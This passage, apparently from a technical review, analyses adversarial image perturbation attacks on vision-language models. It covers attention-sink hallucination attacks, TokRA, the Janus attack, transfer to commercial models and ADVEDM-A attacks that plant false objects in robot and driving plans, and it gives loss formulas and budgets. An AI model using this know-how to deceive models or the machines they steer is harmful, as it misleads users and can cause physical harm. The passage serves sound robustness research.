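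The team also tested the attack on OK-VQA, a set of questions about MSCOCO photographs that require outside knowledge. Under white-box attack at 8/255, accuracy fell from 60.00% to 52.33% for LLaVA-1.5, from 56.33% to 49.66% for InstructBLIP, from 40.66% to 34.00% for MiniGPT-4 and from 55.33% to 53.33% for Shikra. All the scores move in steps of a third of a point, as they would with 100 questions, so LLaVA-1.5's loss amounts to seven or eight questions. Accuracy rose in 8 of the 48 combinations of target, surrogate and budget. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to flaws in the reference answers, but it could also be chance. A wrong answer on OK-VQA is not necessarily a hallucination, since the model may interpret the picture correctly but lack the outside knowledge.

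### Random noise and measurement error

Wang and colleagues compare random noise with the best attack. For MiniGPT-4 with beam search, noise at 2/255 raised the sentence rate by 5.22 points, almost as much as the best attack at any budget, which raised it by 6.46. At equal budgets, noise raised the rate slightly more than the attack in three of the table's twelve cases: MiniGPT-4 at 2/255 and 5/255, and Shikra at 2/255. For InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, noise lowered the rate or barely changed it.

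Noise shouldn't improve a model's accuracy, so the decreases indicate how imprecise the measurements are. Across the three decoding methods, noise changed the rates by between −5.04 and +5.22 points. The paper gives neither error bars nor the number of images. *Beyond Hallucinations*, which introduced HalluBench, used 200. If the rate varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the comparison isn't made image by image, the difference between two averages over 200 images has a standard error of 2.5 points. In that case, many of the individual increases in the table could be due to chance.

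The full set of results is more convincing. The sentence rate rose in all 36 comparisons between attacked and clean images. With noise, it rose in only 15 of 36, and the average change was −0.5 points. The comparisons are not independent, because they share clean rates and presumably images, but such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The attack probably raises the hallucination rate in these models by a few points.

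Wang and colleagues matched the nominal magnitudes of the Gaussian noise and the attack, but the total amount of change may still have differed. Gaussian noise changes most values a little and a few a lot, whereas an attack that follows the sign of the gradient tends to push many values to the limit.

GPT-4's judgement is another source of error. Two human experts marked the hallucinations in responses from MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on clean images and on images attacked at 8/255. For MiniGPT-4, they agreed well with GPT-4, finding that the attack raised the sentence-level hallucination rate by 2.78 points, compared with GPT-4's 2.96. For LLaVA-1.5, the experts found an increase of 5.14 points and GPT-4 found 7.87. The experts' rates were also lower throughout, which Wang and colleagues attribute to true details missing from the annotations. These figures compare averages, so they do not show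 how often the experts and GPT-4 agreed about individual sentences.

Human experts confirmed that the hallucination rate rose. The rate was already high on clean images, where they found hallucinations in 42% of LLaVA-1.5's sentences and 49% of MiniGPT-4's.

### Transfer to other models

A perturbation computed on one of the four models usually raised the hallucination rate in the others. The largest increase was in Shikra, whose sentence-level hallucination rate with beam search rose from 52.95% to 63.85% (10.90 points) on images perturbed against LLaVA-1.5. Images perturbed against Shikra itself raised this rate by at most 4.93 points.

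It is odd for a transferred attack to do better than a direct one. Apart from chance, the most likely reason is that the loss measures attention and internal vectors, which are only loosely related to the number of false sentences. The results at different perturbation budgets also suggest this. Any perturbation allowed at 5/255 is also allowed at 8/255, yet the sentence rates of InstructBLIP and Shikra under beam search were lower at 8/255.

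Wang and colleagues note that transfer works better between models with the same vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra both use CLIP, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use EVA. Averaging their beam-search figures gives an increase of 6.4 points for the four transfers within these pairs and 2.8 points for the eight transfers across pairs. The pattern is the same with the other two decoding methods.

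Two commercial models from 2024 were also tested on perturbed images. The rate of hallucinated words rose by 3.40 points in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and by 5.32 points in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models got attributes and relations wrong more often than they invented content. The increases are about as large as the random changes that noise produced in the open models. No noise comparison was published for the commercial models, so their results are weak evidence that the attack transfers to them.

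### Whether sinks cause the errors

The attack raises the hallucination rate, but this does not prove that attention sinks are the cause. Two observations support the sink explanation. The attention maps of attacked responses show pronounced vertical stripes, and in the breakfast example the false content grew as the chosen token shifted towards punctuation. However, any optimised perturbation may also damage the visual features, and that damage could cause the same errors.

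The transfer results fit this alternative at least as well. All four models have language models from the LLaMA family. If the attack acted mainly on how the language model distributes attention, it would probably transfer reasonably well between all of them, but the vision encoder made a large difference. The OK-VQA results are also hard to explain by sinks in the response, because the scoring rewards short answers, and a short answer has few tokens for an earlier one to influence.

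The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues stopped each response just before its first sink. The attack still raised the share of hallucinated words in InstructBLIP's shortened responses by 10.5 to 17.4 points, depending on the budget, and in MiniGPT-4's by 3.0 to 6.2. If sinks trigger the errors, it should have had little effect. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a test of a defence, but it also shows that much of the harm occurs before any sink appears.

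It would help to run the attack without the attention loss, or without the embedding loss, and see how much of the effect remains. The paper mentions an ablation study as the basis for weighting the losses equally but gives no figures from it. It would also help to compare the attack with a perturbation of the same size that disrupts the model's internal vectors without creating a sink. *KVSmooth* makes a related criticism of research on natural hallucination, that existing methods suppress sinks without explaining why sinks would trigger errors.

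### Replications and later attacks

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Wang and colleagues release their code only on request and for research purposes, to prevent misuse. They tested no model newer than 2024. Su and colleagues describe newer designs with gated attention, which reduces sinks by letting a model scale down the output of its attention. If the attack depends on sinks, it should be weaker against such a model, so trying it on one would be another good test of the explanation.

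Later attacks on attention have different goals. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, use an open model's attention map to decide which regions of an image to perturb, and in what order. They aim to steer a black-box model's description of the image towards chosen content.

*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to the sink attack, comes from a different team and takes the opposite approach, making the response depend more on the image. Its goal is a single perturbed image that produces the same chosen sentence whatever the user asks. With ordinary PGD, the sentence often disappeared when the question changed, and in those cases the response tokens had gone back to attending to the text. The team therefore added a loss that pushes visual tokens to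 receive, on average, at least 1.5 times as much attention as prompt tokens.

With white-box access and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack by Wang, Liu and colleagues made InternVL-2.5-8B, an open model, give the exact target sentence for 95.7% of questions unrelated to the picture, compared with 3.5% for PGD alone. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rates were 66.2% and 1.6%. They also report the kind of ablation that is missing for the sink attack. In a test on InternVL-2.5 with a single target sentence, the success rate on unrelated questions was 99.6% with the attention loss and 14.0% without it.

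The hallucination test used questions from POPE. Each image was optimised on one question so that the model would answer "No, there is nothing in the image". At 16/255 the attack succeeded on 95.6% of the other questions about the same image, compared with 39.6% for PGD. The success rate on unperturbed images was already 22%, so the test probably counts answers other than that exact sentence. The target answer denies everything in the picture, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model will invent objects. It shows that a model can give false answers while attending strongly to the image. If an attacker controls the pixels, more attention to visual tokens can make the model less reliable.

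## Replacing the perceived scene with a chosen one

The attack on attention sinks does not control what the errors contain. To produce a specific false report, such as a cat in a photograph of a dog, an attacker has to include that target in the loss. An output-space attack specifies the target with the words of the answer, and a representation-space attack uses a second image.

### Optimising the words

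In an output-space attack, the attacker chooses a question $q$ and a target answer of $K$ tokens, $y^*_1$ to $y^*_K$, and lowers the average negative logarithm of their probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P\left(y^*_k \mid y^*_{<k},\ x+\delta,\ q\right)$$

Each term is computed as if the model had already produced the earlier target tokens, which is called teacher forcing, so a single pass through the model gives the loss for the whole answer.

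The weakness is that every term in the loss depends on the same question, $q$. The loss is already low when "cat" is the most likely answer to "What is the main object in this image?" Suppose the attack leaves "cat" at 50% and "dog" at 45%. The model answers "cat", but its visual tokens may still represent a dog almost as clearly as before, and it may well say "yes" when asked whether there is a dog. No term directly penalizes traces of the dog, so the attacker gains little by removing them.

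The ordinary PGD attack in *Attention Hijacking* rarely made the model output the target sentence once the question changed. Zhang and colleagues cite a related 2024 study by Bailey and colleagues, who made LLaVA output a fixed string with 94% success under a perturbation limit of 4/255 but could not make it consistently assert a false fact under the same limit.

### Aligning the features

A representation-space attack needs neither a question nor an answer. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) use a simple version in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. They run the target image through the vision encoder, store the resulting vectors, and change the source image until the mean squared difference between its vectors and the stored ones is small. The attack takes little compute because it runs only the encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four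 open models they attacked.

The attacker also has to decide how to compare the two sets of vectors. Zhang and colleagues published an attack in September 2026 called TokRA (token-level representation alignment), which matches the images position by position. An attacker could instead average the vectors of all patches in each image and match the averages, but an average does not record where anything is. A picture with a dog on the left and grass on the right could have nearly the same average as its mirror image.

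TokRA works on the visual tokens that the language model of Qwen3-VL receives. There are four sets of them, which the paper calls streams: the main one at the input and the three that DeepStack adds in the early layers. With $f_s^{(i)}$ for the token at position $i$ in stream $s$, $N$ positions per stream and $x_{\text{tgt}}$ for the target image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(f_s^{(i)}(x+\delta),\ f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{tgt}})\right)$$

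The attacker first resizes the target image to the size of the source so that their token positions match. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when every token points in the same direction as its counterpart in the target. Moving a token towards the target cat picture usually moves it away from the source dog picture, so the loss both adds the target and removes the source.

The optimisation differs slightly from PGD. Zhang and colleagues set $\delta = \epsilon \tanh(\delta_{\text{raw}})$ and adjust $\delta_{\text{raw}}$, which can take any value, instead of projecting back to the limit. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value can change by more than the budget $\epsilon$. The attack runs for 500 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser. The team rounds the result to ordinary 8-bit values before testing it.

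### A strict test on Qwen3-VL

The image test has 469 pairs of source and target photographs from MSCOCO. Qwen3-VL-8B labelled the main subject of each photograph with one word, which gave 102 usable categories. The team paired categories that ranged from distant to closely related in meaning, and built 128 pairs of five-second videos from the MSVD collection in the same way.

Each question about a perturbed image opens a new conversation, so the model cannot adapt an answer to its earlier ones. For a strict success, the model has to:

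- name the target when asked for the main object;
- say "yes" when asked whether the target is there;
- say "no" when asked whether the source object is there.

A fourth question asks for a one-sentence description. The answer must be proper language, but its content does not affect the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judges all the answers. A strict success is a replacement, as defined earlier among the kinds of false report, and both the added object and the denial are checked.

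| Budget | Strict success, Qwen3-VL | Target confirmed, Qwen3-VL | Strict success, Qwen2.5-VL | Target confirmed, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

At 16/255, strict success on Qwen3-VL reached 72%. Results on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL agree closely even though the models have different vision encoders and Qwen2.5-VL has no DeepStack, which suggests that the attack does not depend on a particular design. In both models, as the perturbation budget grows, the target appears well before the source disappears. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the target in 378 of the 469 images, but only 179 images met all three conditions.

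For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used an output-space PGD attack to make the model answer the main-object question with the target's category. At 4/255, this attack beat TokRA on that question but did worse on all the others. Its strict success rate levelled off at about 24% from 4/255 upwards.

The plateau may be partly due to when the attack stops. It moves each pixel value by 0.5/255 per step and ends as soon as the target word is the model's most likely answer, because further optimisation made the language worse. No value can move more than 4/255 in eight steps, so an attack that ends by then produces the same image whether the budget is 4/255 or 16/255. An attack that continued past this stopping point, or optimised over several questions including one about the source, might make better use of a larger budget.

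### How often the model would have said "yes" anyway

Zhang and colleagues don't report answers to these questions on clean images, so there is no direct baseline for how often the model confirms the target. The closest substitute is a targeted version of PA-Attack, which hardly worked in the same paper. At 1/255, it made Qwen3-VL name the target in two of the 469 images and deny the source in two, so the model behaved almost as if the images were clean. Qwen3-VL still answered "yes" when asked about the target in 38 images (8.1%).

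Some of these answers may have been correct. The categories describe only the main subject of each photograph, so a picture of a dog may also contain a person. The paper mentions no check that the target was absent from the source image. Related categories could cause other errors, such as the model accepting a truck as a bus.

With 8% as the baseline, TokRA raised the rate of "yes" answers by about 27 percentage points at 2/255 and 72 points at 4/255. The strict rate needs little correction, because a model given a nearly clean image almost never answers that its main subject is absent. There was no comparison with random noise, but the weak attack partly makes up for this because it also changed the pixels by up to the full budget.

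### Video

On video, at the smallest budget tested (1/255), TokRA achieved strict success on 46 of the 128 pairs (35.9%), and the model confirmed the target in 70.3% of pairs. On images, the same budget produced almost no strict successes.

The table compares the three attacks on video at 2/255.

| Attack | Names target | Describes target as main object | Confirms target | Denies source | Strict success |
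|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokRA | 75.8% | 76.6% | 90.6% | 78.1% | 63.3% |
| Output-space PGD | 17.2% | 25.0% | 60.2% | 28.9% | 6.3% |
| Targeted PA-Attack | 3.9% | 9.4% | 18.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

On video, the output-space attack did badly even at naming the target, the task it was optimised for, so a change of question cannot be its only problem. It also got worse as the model sampled more frames. The share of attacked videos that made the model deny the source fell from 51.6% at half a frame per second to 20.3% at four frames per second. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each extra frame adds evidence of the source, which the attack has to override through the model's answer. TokRA perturbs each pair of frames separately, and its strict success stayed between 55% and 63% across frame rates.

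It is unclear why video should need a smaller budget. The number of visual tokens doesn't seem to explain it, since a fivefold increase made little difference to TokRA. Part of the reason may be that the images and videos came from different collections. The model may also be more likely to answer "yes" about a video. Under the weak attack at 1/255, it did so for 16.4% of videos, twice the rate for images.

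The video attack also requires the attacker to know which frames the model will use. It perturbs only those frames, so a different sampling rate would select clean frames. The team stored the perturbed frames losslessly and passed them directly to the model.

### Erasing the source without adding the target

The failed attack was adapted from PA-Attack, which a different team designed without a target. The original pushes an image's features away from their clean values, giving some tokens more weight than others. Zhang and colleagues modified it to pull the features towards those of a target image, position by position.

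On images, the model denied the source in 0.4% of cases at a budget of 1/255 and in 30.9% at 16/255. Across budgets, it named the target in at most 0.9% of cases and confirmed it in 8.1% to 11.5%. On video at 16/255, it denied the source in 74.2% of cases and named the target in 3.9%. The attack suppressed the source without putting anything definite in its place, whereas the output-space attack added the target but left the source in place.

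Zini and colleagues found a similar gap between disrupting a model and steering it. They attacked four open models using 1,000 randomly paired ImageNet photographs, with perturbation budgets from 0.05 (about 13/255) to 0.20 (51/255). A small language model judged whether the description still matched the original or, for targeted attacks, whether it matched the target. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Targeted attacks succeeded 41–47% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26–30% on FastVLM, 9–25% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

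Zini and colleagues reached a targeted success rate of 9% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with perturbations of about 13/255. TokRA reached 33% on a larger version of the same model with perturbations of 4/255, even though its test was stricter. Zini and colleagues ran 50 steps instead of TokRA's 500 and compared raw encoder outputs, so a low success rate in one study is weak evidence that a model is robust.

The same caution applies to the modified PA-Attack. An ablation of TokRA at 4/255, with the same 469 pairs, helps to narrow down the reason for its failure:

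| Features that the attack aligns | Strict success | Target confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Main stream only | 12.6% | 45.6% |
| DeepStack streams only | 50.1% | 89.8% |
| All four, before the mergers | 47.1% | 89.6% |
| All four, after the mergers (TokRA) | 38.2% | 80.6% |

Aligning features before the mergers worked well, so PA-Attack's use of features from that stage cannot explain its failure. However, it used only the encoder's final layer, which feeds the main stream, and the main stream was by far the weakest target in the ablation. Its step size was also 4/255, so under a budget of 2/255 a single step can move a pixel value from one limit to the other, which is probably too coarse for a precise match. The comparison shows that an attack can erase the source without adding the target, but it is not a fair measure of what PA-Attack's approach could achieve.

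The ablation also shows that TokRA works better when it aligns only the DeepStack streams, which raised strict success from 38.2% to 50.1%, possibly because the encoder's intermediate levels are easier to optimise. This need not conflict with the experiment by Du and colleagues, in which editing the later DeepStack features of Qwen3-VL-8B changed none of its answers about the colour of an object. They left the encoder's final output clean, whereas an attacker who changes pixels to alter the intermediate levels also alters the final output, which depends on them.

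### Semantic fusion

When the source and the target are both partly present, the model often describes a single scene with elements of both. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion. In their main example, the source photograph shows a dog and the target shows a tabby cat. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL described the cat lying on sunlit stone steps, which come from the dog's photograph.

This example counts as a complete replacement because the model named the cat, confirmed it and denied the dog. The strict criterion covers only the labels of the two main subjects, so a rate of 72% means the main object changed in 72% of the images, though the background may still come from the source. An attacker who wanted to keep the scene and add one object would need a more selective loss, since TokRA is designed to move every token.

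The videos show the same split between subject and setting. One was a film scene perturbed towards a clip of potato peeling. The model described someone peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but kept the woman, the outdoor setting and the "SHALIMAR" watermark from the film. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which is in neither video.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with conflicts between an image and a text, where a model usually follows one, most often the text. Here both sides of the conflict are visual, and the language model combines them into a fluent description. This could reflect the model's prior or an accurate reading of mixed features. The blend is itself a hazard, because an attack that fails the strict test can still produce a plausible false description.

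The paper gives no count of fused descriptions. Its closest measure is partial replacement, in which the model confirms the target but fails to name it, fails to deny the source, or both. With TokRA, 42.4% of images were partially replaced at 4/255, and the share fell at larger budgets as more replacements became complete. With the output-space attack, the share was 44.3% and changed little as the budget grew. These outcomes come from separate short questions, so they don't measure how often a single description mixed the two scenes.

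### Limits of the TokRA results

These are white-box results without compression or rescaling, so they apply most directly to someone running an open model on files that arrive unaltered.

The rates also depend on one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Zhang and colleagues did not check against human annotators. The judge is unlikely to misgrade yes-or-no answers, but the main-object question is harder to grade because the judge had to accept synonyms and reject broader or narrower terms. For example, "animal" counted as a failure when the target was a cat.

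TokRA did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps, and the paper gives no results for that model. LLaVA-1.5 may be harder to attack in this way, or the settings may not have suited it. The missing results matter because so much research on natural hallucination uses LLaVA-1.5, and without them the strongest results cover only two generations of one model family.

### The attack on DeepSeek Janus

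An earlier representation-space attack does include tests on clean images. In February 2025, Islam, Jacob Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek on a Trip*, attacked Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that comes in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They averaged the encoder's patch vectors and minimised the squared distance between the two averages:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(x_{\text{tgt}}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

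Here $e_i$ is the vector for patch $i$. The optimisation stopped when the squared distance was at most 1.44 and the cosine similarity at least 0.95, or after 10,000 steps.

The team set no perturbation budget and measured afterwards how much each image had changed, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With the smaller of two learning rates, the perturbed MSCOCO images had an average SSIM of 0.88 and a PSNR of 31.9 decibels. That PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 6.5/255 per pixel value, though some values may have changed much more. A perturbation within 4/255 always has a PSNR of at least 36 decibels, so the Janus images were altered more than TokRA's at 4/255.

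The tests used more than 600 pairs from three sources: MSCOCO photographs, synthetic pictures from the image generator DALL·E 3, and a dataset called SVIT. The team asked about the image in general, about the source's content and about the target's content. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, judged the answers from written reference answers without seeing the images. These are the rates for yes-or-no or similarly direct questions about the target's content, at the smaller learning rate:

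| Dataset | Clean image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 10.0% | 96.5% |
| DALL·E 3 | 4.0% | 94.5% |
| SVIT | 23.2% | 88.4% |

For open-ended questions about the target, the rates rose from 10.0% to 97.5% on MSCOCO, from 32.0% to 80.5% on DALL·E 3 and from 25.8% to 78.5% on SVIT. Natural hallucination does not easily explain increases this large.

They are probably somewhat too large, however, because the judge applied different rules to answers about clean and perturbed images. It failed an answer about a clean image only if the answer contradicted the reference or made an impossible claim, but it failed an answer about a perturbed image if the answer mentioned anything from the target picture. If the original and target pictures both showed a person, a correct mention of the person could count as a hallucination.

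The second rule also counts mixtures as full successes, and the printed examples contain several. In one, a photograph of a desk was perturbed towards one of a skier, and Janus's description included a computer monitor displaying a skier in mid-air. Its response to a question about office items on the desk was that the desk was covered in snow. This looks like the fusion that Zhang and colleagues later described in a different model, Qwen3-VL, even though the attack on Janus did not take positions into account.

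ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording follows a reference text, also suggest mixing. For the 7B model on MSCOCO, overlap with the source's reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.42, while overlap with the target's rose from 0.32 to 0.45. On average, answers about the perturbed images were roughly as close to one scene as to the other.

Islam and colleagues conclude that both versions of Janus are vulnerable, but the evidence for the 1B version is weak. They computed every perturbation on the 7B model and then tested the same images on the 1B model, where overlap with the target's answers rose only from 0.17 to 0.18 on MSCOCO. They do not specify which version produced the hallucination rates, but the small rise on the 1B model suggests that it was the 7B model. The results also cannot show whether size affects robustness, because only the 7B model was attacked directly.

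### Transfer to closed commercial models

The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, so an attacker has to compute the perturbation on surrogates. A perturbation fitted to a single encoder may exploit quirks that other encoders lack, and recent attacks therefore align the image with the target in several encoders at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\left(f_m(x+\delta),\ f_m(x_{\text{tgt}})\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

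where $f_m$ is the $m$-th surrogate encoder and $D_m$ measures the difference between features. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, compare both a summary vector for the whole image and clusters of similar patches. They pair the clusters by optimal transport, a method for matching two sets at the lowest total cost, and reduce the influence of clusters that have no good match. Unlike TokRA, this lets a patch in one corner match a patch in another. They also vary the brightness and colour balance during optimisation, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of any one encoder.

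The newest results, from late 2026, cover OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network called SPARK to produce an initial perturbation from the source and target images. An existing method, PRAF-Attack, then refined it for 300 steps on five surrogate encoders, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each test set had 1,000 image pairs.

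| Model | PRAF-Attack alone, all pairs | With SPARK, all pairs | With SPARK, ImageNet (familiar classes) | With SPARK, ImageNet (new classes) | With SPARK, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.9% | 63.9% | 72.1% | 70.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 44.6% | 50.7% | 47.0% | 36.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26.2% | 30.6% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 17.3% |

Familiar classes are those in SPARK's training data. ObjectNet is a separate collection of photographs. The models ran with reasoning off or set low.

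The criterion for success here is weaker than TokRA's. The commercial model wrote short captions for the perturbed image and the target image, and a language model, Qwen-3.8-27B, rated their similarity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as a success. The commercial model was not asked whether the source object was still there, and the judge was told to be lenient about extra details, so a caption that mixed the source and target scenes could pass. By this measure, the transferred attack succeeded on 84.0% of the familiar ImageNet pairs for Qwen3-VL-8B. TokRA reached only 72% on its own pairs at the same budget, despite having direct access to the model, most likely because its criterion was stricter.

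Chance agreement is a smaller concern. AnyAttack, an older method that barely worked in these tests, averaged 0.3% to 1.2% across six open models, so unrelated images rarely produce similar captions. The choice of judge matters much more. When Shahgir and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Terra rate the same captions from the open models, the average success of PRAF-Attack alone rose from 72.6% to 82.4% on the familiar ImageNet classes and from 53.6% to 68.6% on ObjectNet.

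A stricter threshold lowers the rates sharply. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026), which introduced PRAF-Attack, reports results at a similarity threshold of 0.8, which requires the two captions to have the same subject and closely related content. PRAF-Attack succeeded in 54.3% of cases on GPT-4o, 30.7% on Claude 4.7, 25.5% on Gemini 3.1 and 17.7% on GPT-5.4. M-Attack, a 2025 method whose paper claimed a success rate above 90% on GPT-4o in its title, succeeded in 22.4% of cases on that model and 2.1% on GPT-5.4. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that M-Attack's rate at a threshold of 0.9 was 0.3% on GPT-5.4 and 3.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) compares two newer attacks and finds the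 same decline as the threshold rises.

The budget also has a large effect. On the six open models, PRAF-Attack with three surrogates succeeded on 61.6% of the familiar ImageNet pairs at 16/255 and on 22.5% at 8/255. Adding SPARK raised the rate at 8/255 only to 25.4%. Shahgir and colleagues give no figures for the commercial models at 8/255, but there is little reason to expect the success rate to fall less on those models. TokRA, which has full access to the model, works at much smaller budgets than these transfer attacks, 2/255 and 4/255.

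Commercial models differ in vulnerability, and their order has changed over time. *Steal the Patch Size*, which tested two older models in July 2026, reports success rates of up to 86.5% on GPT-4o but at most 18.5% on Claude 3.7. In the newest tests, which cover three models, Claude Opus 5.5 is the easiest to mislead and GPT-6.1 Sol the hardest. The July paper links transfer to how a model resizes an image and divides it into patches. Its tests indicate that GPT-4o resizes images to a fixed 512 by 512 pixels and uses patches of 16 pixels a side, while Claude 3.7 accepts varying sizes and uses patches of 14 pixels a side. Perturbations tailored to GPT-4o's format raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 78.5% to 86.5% and lowered it on Claude 3.7 from 13.5% to 4.5%.

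Most of these experiments send images through APIs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) also shows examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received perturbed images through their websites. The perturbations survived any processing the websites applied, at least in the cases chosen for display. All three models described an image of a panda as a dog. The effect was less complete for an image of a bird perturbed towards a pair of scissors, where the descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

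## Adding one object, attribute or line of text

Ordinary hallucination usually puts one false item in a mostly accurate description. An attack that imitates this is harder to notice than one that replaces the whole scene, which anyone looking at the picture would reject. It can also do more damage when a machine acts on the description.

*ADVEDM* (2025) presents attacks of this kind on vision-language models that control vehicles and robots. Such a model receives an image and fixed task instructions, reasons step by step and outputs a plan. If an attack makes a road look like a plate of fruit, the image no longer fits the instructions, and the model reports that it cannot decide. To make the machine act wrongly, the attacker needs a plan that is wrong but still makes sense. One variant of the attack removes an object, and the other, ADVEDM-A, adds one while trying to leave everything else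 unchanged.

In a grey-box attack, the attacker has access to the target's vision encoder but not its language model. This level of access is realistic for many robots because developers often use a public encoder unchanged and fine-tune only the language model on private data.

### How ADVEDM-A adds an object

The attacker chooses an object that is not in the image, such as a cup, and picks a place for it by hand. The best place is a patch of background, here 100 by 100 pixels, whose features have little similarity to the names of the objects in the scene. A text-to-image model then generates a reference picture that contains only the cup. The attacker uses a picture because CLIP-style encoders place images and text in somewhat separate regions of their shared space, so a word is a poor target for the patch's features.

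Three losses shape the perturbation. The first concerns the encoder's summary vector for the whole image, $c$, which should end up between those of the original $x$ and the reference $x_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\cos\big(c(x+\delta),\ (1-\alpha)\,c(x)+\alpha\,c(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two images count equally. The other losses work on individual patches. Let $p_i$ be the vector of patch $i$ and $a_i$ the attention it receives. Inside the chosen region $R$, the attack matches the reference picture, and outside it, the original:

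$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = -\sum_{i\in R}\cos\big(a_i p_i(x+\delta),\ a'_i p_i(x_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fix}} = -\sum_{i\notin R}\cos\big(a_i p_i(x+\delta),\ a'_i p_i(x)\big)$$

The new weights $a'_i$ are meant to shift attention towards the added object, since background patches normally receive little. They are 0.4 times the reference picture's attention inside the region and 0.6 times the original attention outside it. How much this helps is unclear, because the paper has no test without the reallocation. The weights cancel out if the comparison runs patch by patch, since cosine similarity ignores vector length, but the formulas don't show whether it does.

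The attack adds the three losses with weights of 0.8, 2 and 0.3 and runs for 500 steps with a budget of 8/255. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fix}}$ preserves the rest of the scene. Without it, about 40% of the original objects remained in the description, compared with about 72% in the main test. Dropping either of the other losses sharply reduced the success rate.

### Success rates

| Task | Models | Images | Average success |
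|---|---|---|---|
| Describing MSCOCO photographs | Five general models | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Driving, Dolphins benchmark | Three general models and Dolphins, a driving model | 100 | 71.5% |
| Driving, DriveLM-nuScenes | The same four | 100 | 76.3% |
| Robot arm | Three general models and EmbodiedGPT, a robotics model | 100 | 64.5% |

An attack on descriptions succeeds if the added object appears in the text. An attack on driving or the robot arm succeeds if the model produces the plan the team would expect were the object really there. Success on descriptions varied only from 67% to 73% across the five general models, which include LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, all from 2023. Older attacks that disrupt the whole image produced the expected plan in fewer than 20% of driving cases.

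On average, 71.6% of the objects in a model's description of the clean image also appeared in its description of the attacked image, compared with 11% to 19% for the older attacks. The 71.6% is hard to interpret on its own because two descriptions of the same photograph can differ without any attack, and there was no comparison with random noise. The measure also ignores extra errors. If the first description lists a plate, a table and a lamp, and the second lists those three plus a cup, a dog and a bicycle, the score is still 100%. The results therefore don't show how many descriptions contained exactly one new false item.

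The attack was too weak at a budget of 4/255, and from 12/255 upwards it began to destroy the other objects. In a transfer attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, using four surrogate encoders and a budget of 16/255, ADVEDM-A's success rate fell by about 30 points, to roughly 40%.

### From a false cup to a wrong action

One photograph from the robot test shows a CD on a toy car, with a toy person and a triangle nearby. Given the clean image, the model plans to lift the CD off the car and then stand the toy person on the triangle.

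The attack perturbs the picture so that the encoder produces cup-like features for one part of the image. In its reasoning, the model correctly lists the CD, the car, the toy person and the triangle, then adds a cup. It treats the cup as the intended container and plans to remove the CD and put the toy person into the cup. Software converts the plan into control code for the arm. The plan's first step is still correct, and nothing in the text suggests a fault. Under an older attack, the model reported an apple and a book and abandoned the task.

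In a similar driving example, with a green light and a truck ahead, the model's original output is to continue straight at a safe distance. After the attack, the output includes a pedestrian at the intersection and a decision to brake. It still mentions the green light, but not the truck or the cars in the next lane, so this example is weaker evidence that the attack leaves the rest of the description unchanged.

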